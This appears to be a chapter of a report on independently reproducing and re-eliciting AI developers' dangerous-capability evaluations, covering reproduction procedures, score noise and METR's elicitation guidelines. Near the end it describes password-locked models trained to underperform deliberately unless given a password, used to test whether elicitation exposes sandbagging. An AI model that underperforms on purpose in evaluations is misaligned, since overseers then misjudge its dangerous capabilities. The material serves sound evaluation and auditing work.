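Developers worry about their intellectual property. A good scaffold is valuable to competitors, log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how between them. Developers can let reviewers query and fine-tune a model while keeping the weights on the company's servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also borrows safeguards from other fields. In American patent cases, experts inspect source code on the owner's secured computers,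 take no copies and have every inspection logged, and the same arrangement would work for evaluation code. Some senior bank examiners in the US must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Confidentiality agreements cover much of the remaining risk.

The questions and run logs of a biological test may contain dangerous instructions. This is a strong reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a vetted reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* already makes this distinction, reserving in-depth methods for trusted networks and limiting private datasets to private disclosure. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers redact details that don't affect the result and share the riskiest reports only with evaluators that have strong security. Under STREAM, a developer can leave hazardous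 details out of its report if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for them.

The demand on staff time is harder to avoid. The developer's staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. Standard contracts and a single contact person reduce the work, much of which resembles taking on a new employee. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies already accept outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak, because the companies volunteered for limited access and might refuse more. A reviewer has a better chance of winning agreement by keeping the request small. If the request covers only one decisive result, the developer already has the code, settings and logs, because it needed them to run the test.

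## Repeating a test under the developer's own settings

Once reviewers have the model, the code and the run logs, they can try to reproduce the developer's score. Most of this work is bookkeeping, and the main risk is mistaking a fault in their own setup for one in the developer's. There is no settled standard. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers debugging in a separate section, alongside writing the code and running the test.

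### The procedure

1. Fix the versions. Record the model checkpoint, the evaluation code, the task files, the software environment for the tools and the grader model, and stop all of them from updating. Before the first run, write down how close a score must come to count as a match.
2. Run a few tasks, perhaps ten. Take about half from those the model solved in every one of the developer's attempts, because a failure there probably means the setup is broken. Include some of the longest tasks, which run into limits first.
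3. Compare the logs with the developer's. The model's own words will vary from run to run, but the opening instructions and tool descriptions should be identical, and tool output should come back in the same format. Check how many tokens each attempt used and why it stopped.
4. Run the whole set several times, with at least as many attempts as the developer made. A single run can come out high or low by luck.
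5. Compare the results task by task, since two runs can have the same total and still disagree on many tasks.
6. If the scores differ, change one setting at a time until something explains the mismatch.

Logging software makes the comparison much easier. The research group Epoch AI runs its benchmarks on Inspect, an open-source library from the UK government that collects the settings of each evaluation and displays them in a log viewer. If the developer and the reviewer both use Inspect, the reviewer can compare the two sets of records side by side.

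The reviewer should also run the developer's saved answers through the reviewer's own copy of the grader. If the scores differ from the developer's, the scoring has changed. This check doesn't require running the model being tested.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's model solved 40 of 100 tasks and the reviewer's run solves only 31. The reviewer's run fails 11 tasks that the developer's run solved, and solves 2 that it failed. In 8 of those 11 tasks, the reviewer's attempt stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens, while the developer's successful attempts took between 20,000 and 30,000. The reviewer raises the output limit to the developer's value and runs the 11 tasks again, and 8 now succeed.

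The 8 successes overstate the effect of the new limit, because some of the 11 failed by bad luck and would succeed on a second try under any settings. So the reviewer also reruns the 11 under the old limit, and 2 succeed. The difference between 8 and 2 is decent evidence that the old limit caused failures. A new run of the whole set then gives 39.

The reviewer is trying to restore the developer's configuration. A matching score is only a sign of having done so, because someone who tries enough settings will eventually reproduce the developer's score by accident. A setting counts as the explanation for a mismatch only if the developer's records or staff confirm that the original run used it. This rule also helps when two settings are wrong at once. If the reasoning effort and the output limit are both too low, correcting only the effort makes the model write more, so more answers are cut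 off and the score may fall. A reviewer who looked only at the score would then change the effort back to the wrong setting.

Some mismatches will survive all this. The reviewer should then report the difference as unexplained and list the settings they tried.

### Common causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Effect | Usual sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model compression (quantization) | Rounding makes the model slightly less accurate | Small losses across many tasks; shifted log-probabilities |
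| Prompt template | The model receives text in an unfamiliar layout | Wrongly formatted answers; failures on easy tasks |
| Output limit | Long answers break off | Many attempts end at exactly the same length without a final answer |
| Reasoning effort | The model reasons for less or more time | Typical reasoning length differs from the developer's; hard tasks change most |
| Tool versions | A command or library behaves differently | Error messages that are absent from the developer's logs |
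| Time limits | Slow attempts stop early | Failed attempts end after the same number of minutes; scores drop when servers are busy |
| Machine resources | The system kills programs that need more memory | Programs die without an ordinary error, often on different tasks each time |
| Revised task set | Some questions or answers are different | File hashes differ; the same few tasks change in every run |
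| Different grader | The same answer gets a different mark | The developer's saved answers get a new score |

Quantization means storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. A model's official version is sometimes quantized. For example, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights and says that training took the compression into account. A reviewer should therefore look for the version the developer tested, which may not be the one with the most bits.

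The service that runs the model can also introduce errors. Many testers reach models through an API provider, a company that hosts models and sells access to them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at these providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models. Dangerous capability tests usually involve very new models, so a low score from a newly set up server may be partly due to these errors.

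Even a simple question-and-answer test comes in several versions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that evaluation libraries use different prompt wording and temperature settings for GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of science questions. The tasks in a test can also change while its name stays the same. ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, has more than one version.

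A developer's settings can also change from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic apparently left reasoning off through Claude Opus 4.5 and turned it on for Opus 4.6, according to *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. Anthropic averaged Opus 4.5's score over 5 trials, Opus 4.6's over 25 and Opus 4.7's over 5. A reviewer who took the settings from the previous model's report could easily get the reasoning setting wrong.

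Testers can easily overlook machine resources because they seem unrelated to the model. Agents usually work inside a container, a sealed software environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit on how much it can use. Anthropic explains that if the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use can kill a container in which the model would otherwise have succeeded. The host used for the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, lets containers briefly use more than their allotted memory. Two testers who specify the same amount of memory can therefore see different failures. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource configurations to measure the effect.

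Token budgets can mislead too, because testers count tokens differently. CAISI sets its budgets in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads its growing record at every step, so its total input becomes very large. For example, an attempt with 400,000 output tokens, 600,000 unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens uses 400,000 + 138,000 + 400,000 = 938,000 weighted tokens, just inside a budget of 1 million. The unweighted count of input and output is 20.4 million. A reviewer who copied the 1 million budget without the weights would stop the agent after about a twentieth of those tokens.

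### How CAISI checked its setup

CAISI's 2026 evaluations of Chinese models include published examples of a reproduction check. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a change FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as recent.) DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own cloud servers.

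In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends for context length (how much text the model can take in at once), maximum output, temperature, system prompt and thinking. It also followed DeepSeek's advice on keeping the model's earlier reasoning available as it works. To rule out errors in how it was running the model, CAISI then ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported.

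CAISI reports its own score, 90%, but not DeepSeek's score or how close the two had to be to count as a match. Readers have to look up DeepSeek's score to judge how good the match was.

The two organisations still disagreed about how capable the model was. On DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's own results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show where the difference comes from.

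| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |
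| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |

The models are close on science and mathematics. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three benchmarks, and V4 Pro trails by 14 to 17 points on each. CAISI combines its results using a statistical model that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It gives equal weight to five subject areas, so hacking and abstract puzzles each count as much as mathematics. The combined scores are 800 for V4 Pro and 999 for Opus 4.6. On this scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 would solve about three in four of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

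So DeepSeek and CAISI could agree on a benchmark score and still differ by six months on what the model could do. CAISI's suite has two advantages over a developer's own selection. CAISI chose it in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks after seeing the results. Also, two of its benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training.

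But a choice of benchmarks can be biased even if it is made in advance. CAISI's duties include assessing international competition in AI, and it now lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among its aims. Outsiders also cannot repeat the private tests. And the benchmarks may explain only part of the difference, because CAISI ran its agent tests with its own scaffold and token budgets, and DeepSeek's model might have scored higher under different ones. The hacking score matters most for dangerous capabilities, but it is the least reliable number in the table because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

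### GLM-5.2 and the missing prompt

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a slightly fuller check. CAISI ran the model with 8-bit weights (the FP8 version) instead of the original 16-bit weights because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its users, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's reported results on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition to rule out configuration errors and confirm that the 8-bit weights had not significantly weakened the model.

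The matches are better evidence about configuration than about compression. They suggest that compression had little effect on the scores only if Z.ai got its scores from the 16-bit version, not if it also used 8 bits. Running both versions on the same questions would have measured the effect, but CAISI reports no such comparison. It also omits the AIME 2026 score itself.

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, or about three to six problems on a test with 58. CAISI doesn't explain the effect. The prompt may have helped the model reason better, or it may have made the answers easier for the grader to find. A reviewer could tell which by reading the answers that changed from wrong to right.

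CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It hasn't fully explained the gap, which it says is probably due to differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. CAISI gives every model the same simple agent and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it may understate what each model can do with better support.

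### Kimi K3

The next assessment, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated on August 12, does not mention reproducing a benchmark or say whether the two institutes used Moonshot's recommended settings. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI's (2025) short account of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also does not mention a reproduction check.

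The institutes concluded that K3 was well below the best American models at cyberattacks. A badly broken setup is unlikely, since K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 averaged step 11.

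A milder fault, such as a short output limit, could have lowered K3's score and still left it ahead of GLM-5.2. Only a serious fault could explain the whole gap between K3 and the best models, which gained full control of the target program on an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while K3 did so on none. The broad conclusion is probably right, but a reproduction check would make the exact size of the gap more certain.

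GLM-5.2's 24% differs slightly from the 21.4% in CAISI's own July assessment of the model on the same benchmark, which had a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither publication explains the difference. It could come from chance, a change of settings or a different way of calculating the score, so even a tester's own earlier results need to be reported with their settings.

### How far a match reaches

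GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 measure general ability in science and mathematics. Neither tests whether a model can help with an attack. Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no cyber score to reproduce. Instead, CAISI adjusted its ExploitBench scaffold to closely match the official public version, which is a sensible substitute. A reviewer in the same position could also run the benchmark on a different model whose score the benchmark's makers have published. If the reviewer gets a matching score, the test setup probably works.

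Reproducing a developer's score is evidence only about the parts of the setup that the test used. Matching a GPQA-Diamond score is good evidence that the weights, prompt template and output limit are correct, at least for short questions, but it is no evidence about tools, memory or time limits, which a multiple-choice test barely uses. A model could answer every science question correctly and still fail a hacking task because the scaffold parsed its commands incorrectly. To check the setup for an agent test, the reviewer needs to reproduce the developer's score on at least one other agent test.

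A reviewer also can't learn much about a developer's effort on dangerous capability tests from its scores on general benchmarks. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own runs for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most agreed closely, so a reviewer who gets a very different score should first suspect their own setup. But developers want high scores on GPQA and benefit from low scores on dangerous capability tests, so agreement on GPQA is no substitute for checking those tests.

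Reproducing the developer's result on the dangerous capability test is much more useful, but it still cannot show whether the elicitation was good. If Z.ai had reported its mathematics scores without its special prompt, CAISI could have repeated the test exactly and got the same lower scores without learning that a few lines of formatting instructions would raise them.

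## Telling a real difference from chance variation

Two runs of the same test under the same settings rarely give the same score. A reviewer whose result differs from the developer's therefore needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. On a test with 40 tasks, that difference can easily be ten points.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model picks each token at random, weighted by probability. The temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely one. A different word early on can lead an agent to try a different approach, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

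*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation (the typical distance between one run's score and the average) was 1.5 points for the median combination.

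This noise is proportional to 1/√n for a test of n tasks, so it grows as tests get smaller. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become 1.5 × √(500/40) = 5.3 points on 40 tasks with a similar mix of difficulty. The difference between two single runs of the 40-task test would then have a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation as before when they set the temperature to 0, even though the model then always picks the most likely token and repeated runs should be identical. In one case, two runs wrote the same first 93 tokens, and then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

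Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives varying server load as the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature 0, in a passage that Willison quotes in a blog post. A server processes many requests together, and the number it handles at once can affect the order in which it adds up figures. Changing the order can change the rounding, and that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the lab asked one model for 1,000 answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. With software that kept the order of the sums fixed, all 1,000 were identical.

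Changing the type or number of graphics processors can also change the results, even at temperature 0, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats.

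Reviewers who run the model on their own servers can remove most of this numerical variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode that slows the server by about 34% on average. This mode is useful for checking whether two setups are identical, but it doesn't make a score more accurate. A repeatable run is still only one of the many the model could have produced, and its score may be unusually high or low.

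Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a bad idea because it changes the model's behaviour, as Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0. A developer who set the temperature to 0 for reproducibility could therefore under-elicit a model by 11 percentage points.

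Machine resources can change a test score by several points. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 experiment, the score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones, and the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. On SWE-bench, giving the model five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. Segato advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless both sides documented and matched their configurations.

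A difference in memory limits shifts every run in the same direction, so repeating the runs won't average it out. The reviewer has to match the limits or test under both. Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead set its limits high enough that they should not affect the scores, with eight hours for every task. Segato also mentions anecdotal evidence that scores vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers. A reviewer comparing two configurations should therefore alternate between them over the same days, so that slow periods affect both.

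Both sides also need the same rule for crashed runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, excluded infrastructure failures from its analysis, which were about 27% of attempts. At that crash rate, if a model solves 40% of its tasks when nothing crashes, a tester who counts crashes as failures would report about 29%. But excluding crashes can inflate the score if the hardest tasks crash most often, so the reviewer should calculate the score both ways.

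Grader inconsistency varies with the grader and the marking scheme, so the reviewer has to measure it. The simplest way is to grade the same saved answers several times. If an AI grader in effect tosses a coin on 4 of 40 answers, those answers alone give the score a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Repeated grading won't reveal a grader that is always too strict.

### How tasks and runs combine

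The choice of tasks is another source of variation. A test's designers could have written many other tasks of the same kind, and the model would have scored somewhat differently on them. Miller's analysis separates this from the variation between runs. Let p be the model's true success rate on a task, meaning the share of attempts it would solve if it tried forever. For a test of n tasks with K runs of each:

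variance of the mean score = (variance of p across tasks)/n + (average of p(1 − p))/(nK)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Dividing by K affects only the second term, so more runs give a more precise estimate of how the model does on these tasks but no information about tasks the designers left out. In the extreme case, a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Every run then scores exactly 50%, but a new set of tasks could easily give 45% or 55%.

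Miller considers a case where tasks' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of p is then 1/12, and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. On 40 tasks, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points with one run, 5.6 with four and 5.0 with ten. More runs cannot reduce it below 4.6. A tester who treated the 400 attempts from ten runs as 400 independent tasks would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points, half the correct figure.

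Scores vary by chance partly because of which questions were chosen and partly because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore the first source of variation. This applies to a reviewer checking whether a developer reported the right score, because both used the same tasks. A claim about the model's general ability in hacking or virology must account for both sources.

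### An error bar that covers only repeated runs

Evaluators often publish error bars without saying which kind of variation they include. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% on its Virology Capabilities Test, without defining the ±. The test has 322 questions, and SecureBio ran each model on it at least ten times.

The printed ± almost certainly covers only variation between repeated runs, not the choice of questions. If the model always got each question right or always got it wrong, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48/322), or 2.8 points. Less consistent answers would lower this figure but add variation between runs. With ten runs, the total standard error could not fall below 0.9 points even if every question were equally hard, and reaching the printed 0.3 would take more than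 80 runs. If the printed figure is a standard error from ten runs, the choice of questions contributes a further standard error of 2.6 points.

SecureBio's ±0.3 is the right figure for a reviewer who plans to run the same 322 questions again, but it is far too small for a claim about virology skills in general. The same problem affects SecureBio's World Class Bio test, where the model scored 53.2% ± 0.6% on 96 questions, but the choice of questions could contribute up to 5.1 points of uncertainty.

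Unlike SecureBio's error bar, the one in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows for the choice of tasks. The model solved 39.3% ± 2.9% of 285 hacking challenges, and the standard error for a sample of 285 tasks, √(0.393 × 0.607/285), is also 2.9 points. A reader comparing the two reports might think SecureBio's test was ten times as precise, although the two tests are of similar size. Wang similarly criticizes the original Terminal-Bench paper because its confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs.

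### Comparing the same tasks

When both sides use the same tasks, a reviewer can do much better than comparing two totals. A task that is hard for one side is usually hard for the other, so subtracting the results task by task removes much of the variation in difficulty. If d is the reviewer's success rate on a task minus the developer's, then:

standard error of the gap = SD(d)/√n

Pairing the results by task can help even with a single run on each side. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the developer's model solved 40 of 100 tasks and the reviewer's run solved 31. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the 9-point gap has a standard error of 6.7 points, so z (the gap divided by its standard error) is 1.3. Testers usually require 1.96, which chance alone would exceed in either direction 5% of the time. But the reviewer's run failed 11 tasks that the developer's run had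 solved, and solved only 2 that the developer's run had failed. If each of those 13 tasks was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

Repeated runs help more. Suppose a developer gets 30% on 40 tasks and a reviewer gets 45% with a new scaffold, each from a single run. If the reviewer compares only the totals, the standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) = 10.7 points

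and z is 1.4. A 15-point gap could be the difference between a safe model and one that needs stronger safeguards, and this comparison can't tell it from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size (80% power), each side would need about 160 tasks.

A reviewer usually can't write 120 more tasks, but can run the existing ones again. If both sides run each task ten times, and the differences between their scores on each task have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error falls to 0.25/√40, or about 4 percentage points, and z rises to 3.8. The table shows how much each step contributes, assuming that p(1 − p) averages 1/6 on both sides.

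| Comparison on 40 tasks | Standard error | z for a 15-point gap | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, totals only | 10.7 points | 1.4 | 30 points |
| One run each, task by task | 9.5 points | 1.6 | 27 points |
| One developer run, ten reviewer runs, task by task | 7.3 points | 2.1 | 20 points |
| Ten runs each, task by task | 4.0 points | 3.8 | 11 points |

The situation in the third row is common, since many developers run a test only once or twice. The reviewer's extra runs can't reduce the noise in the developer's score, but ten runs under the developer's settings give the reviewer a much steadier baseline than the developer's single run. This is another reason to reproduce the test before trying to improve on it.

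Wang's measurements suggest that repeated runs are usually worthwhile. Across many tests and pairs of models, when both models answered the same questions, the variation between runs was typically larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that a typical comparison of total scores can detect is about 11 points. Comparing the models question by question or averaging over runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. However, Wang compared different models, and a change of scaffold may help some tasks far more than others, in which case the choice of tasks will matter more than these figures suggest.

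A reviewer needs many more runs to detect a small gap than a large one. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs on each side of the comparison, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply only to claims about those 500 tasks.

Picking the best of many methods also biases the score upward. Suppose a reviewer tries ten equally good prompts on the 40 tasks, running each prompt once. With the same average of p(1 − p), the best of the ten scores will on average be about 10 points above the true score by luck. The reviewer should run the winning prompt again and report only the new runs.

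#### Small tests and related tasks

The usual error bars assume that a test's average score follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests to see how often the usual 95% intervals contained the true score. The intervals did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

The method doesn't work when a model fails every task, because the formula then gives an error of zero. This matters for dangerous capability tests because a score of 0% may be the developer's main evidence of safety. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval. For a model that solved 0 of 40 tasks in a single run, the 95% Wilson interval extends from 0% to about 9%.

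Miller recommends the bell-curve method for tests in general, but many dangerous capability tests have only tens of tasks, and there is a strong case against using the method on tests that small. For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method gave reliable intervals. In the table above, the z of 3.8 is large enough to indicate a real difference despite this problem, but a reviewer should treat the z of 2.1 as weak evidence.

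Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a biology test asks five questions about each of eight laboratory protocols, for example, a model that misunderstands one protocol may get all five of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. For the biology test, the simplest remedy is to average the differences within each protocol and treat the test as having eight results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses the same issue for testers planning how precise a test will be.

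### Gains on a few tasks

The pattern of gains across tasks can be more informative than the average gain. Suppose the model solved a task in 0 of 10 attempts under the developer's settings and in 8 of 10 under the reviewer's. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that all eight successes would fall on the reviewer's side if the settings made no difference, which is about 0.0004. Testing 40 tasks makes a chance result more likely, so the reviewer should divide the usual limit of 0.05 by 40, giving 0.00125. The result is well below this limit. A rise from 0 to 7 successes would have a probability of about 0.0015, which is just above it.

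Many elicitation fixes produce this pattern because they remove an obstacle that only some tasks have. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a statistical model, and some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight memory limits, the installation fails before the work begins. More memory prevents this failure but doesn't help on tasks that need little memory. Segato names two other tasks where extra memory significantly improved results. Noise, by contrast, produces small gains on some tasks and small losses on others.

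An average can hide a large gain on a few tasks. If two tasks rise from 0 of 10 to 9 of 10 and the other 38 don't really change, the total goes up by only 4.5 points. With a standard error of about 4 points, a reviewer who looked only at the average would dismiss this as noise. Yet by Fisher's exact test, the probability of a gain that large by chance is about 0.00006 for each of the two tasks. If one of them is a critical step in an attack, the gain matters much more than a 4.5-point rise in the average would suggest.

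Repeated runs are essential for telling a real difference from chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300. A fix that mainly helps one task could produce this pattern, but so could one lucky attempt. With little extra compute, the reviewer can find out which by running only the suspicious tasks ten more times under each setting and judging them on the new runs alone.

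Some real improvements are spread across the whole test. Longer reasoning, for example, may help a little on most tasks. No single task will then pass the Fisher test, which Bowyer and colleagues note is overly cautious with small samples. A real improvement of this kind shows up as scores that rise on far more tasks than they fall on, and the paired comparison of averages is the better way to detect it.

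### Showing that two scores agree

A reviewer who finds no significant difference has not shown that the developer's score is right. In the example with one run each, the gap was 15 points and z was 1.4. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from −6 to 36 points, which is consistent both with perfect elicitation by the developer and with a model more than twice as capable as the developer reported. A small, noisy re-test will nearly always find "no significant difference", so a developer that wanted a favourable review would have reason to prefer that kind of re-test.

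In Anthropic's experiment, raising the resource limits from one to three times the specified amount lifted the Terminal-Bench score by about 2 points, with p = 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large 40% of the time. Segato treats the change as noise and recommends the higher limit partly because it leaves scores roughly unchanged. But the data don't establish that the limit has no effect on the score. If the p-value is two-sided, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. The recommendation may still be sensible, since the higher limit cut infrastructure errors by about two-thirds.

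To show agreement, the reviewer has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter (the margin), and then show that the true difference is smaller. The margin should be based on the safety decision, not on the noise in the test, because a margin based on noise would make agreement easiest to show on the noisiest tests.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 38% against a threshold of 50%. Before the first run, the reviewer sets and records a margin of 6 points, half the distance to the threshold. Only a higher score would threaten the safety conclusion, so the reviewer checks the upper end of the range, which is the measured gain over the developer's score plus 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence. If the gain is 2 points and the standard error is 4, the upper end is 8.6 points, which exceeds the margin, so the result is inconclusive. If the standard error is 2 points, the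 upper end is 5.3, and the reviewer can say that the scores agree within the margin.

The reviewer can also calculate in advance how much testing is needed. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good configurations are equally good, the reviewer needs a standard error of about 2.4 points. A claim about the same 40 tasks then requires about 15 runs of each task with each configuration, if the average of p(1 − p) is again 1/6. A claim about the ability in general requires about 110 tasks, if the differences between tasks again have a standard deviation of 0.25. A reviewer who can't do either should say before starting that the test can detect a large gap but can't confirm agreement.

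When a reproduction uses the same settings, a score that is too low suggests a mismatch as much as one that is too high, so the margin applies in both directions. The scores match only if the entire range of 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured gap lies within the margin. CAISI stated no margin for its GPQA-Diamond check on GLM-5.2, where the standard error was 2.0 points, so even scores four points apart could have counted as a match.

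A difference can also be real but too small to matter. With enough runs, a reviewer might find a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5. That gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is well inside a 6-point margin, so the developer's conclusion would stand.

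## Testing again with the reviewer's own methods

An independent re-elicitation needs a procedure that guards against scoring the model too low or too high.

### METR's 2024 procedure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for elicitation, the first detailed procedure of this kind. Testers who follow them try to measure what the model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, because thieves might retrain a stolen model and users of a public one will try many prompts and tools. They try things out on one set of tasks, the development set, and take the final measurement on another, the test set.

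1. Do the basic work. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools. Give it a command line, room to reason and a way to keep track of long tasks. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, use the best one.
2. Sort the failures on the development set. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a cut-off task description, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.
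3. Fix what can be fixed and repeat. Stop when no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has had attention. It is also acceptable to stop after dealing with the five main causes if new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the test set. If a spurious failure occurs, fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures stand.
5. Look for warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task suggest a crash, an ambiguous task or lucky guesses. If reruns lower the total, someone may be gaming the test.
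6. Report why the model failed each task, and declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure is good enough, the model should score as well without the password as with it.

METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. On its *Resources* page, METR estimated that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, and warned that misclassified failures could raise or lower the score.

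Counting spurious failures as successes is the riskiest part. One METR researcher later estimated that only about half of the failures METR had classed as spurious in earlier models could be fixed with a little effort. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 tasks and fails another 10 for apparently spurious reasons. Counting all 10 as successes gives 55%, while counting half gives 42.5%. A model that gets past a broken tool may also fail later for a real reason. The reviewer should fix the faults and rerun the tasks wherever possible, and use the higher count only as a cautious upper estimate.

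### The o1-preview test

Later in 2024, METR tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering, along with the smaller o1-mini. Neither did better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on what they could do. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had only about ten days with the models, and its access ended before it could find out how much more they would improve.

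If METR had stopped after its first few days, it would have reported a lower score, and readers could not have told from that score that more work would raise it. A reviewer should therefore report how the score changed during the work as well as the final score.

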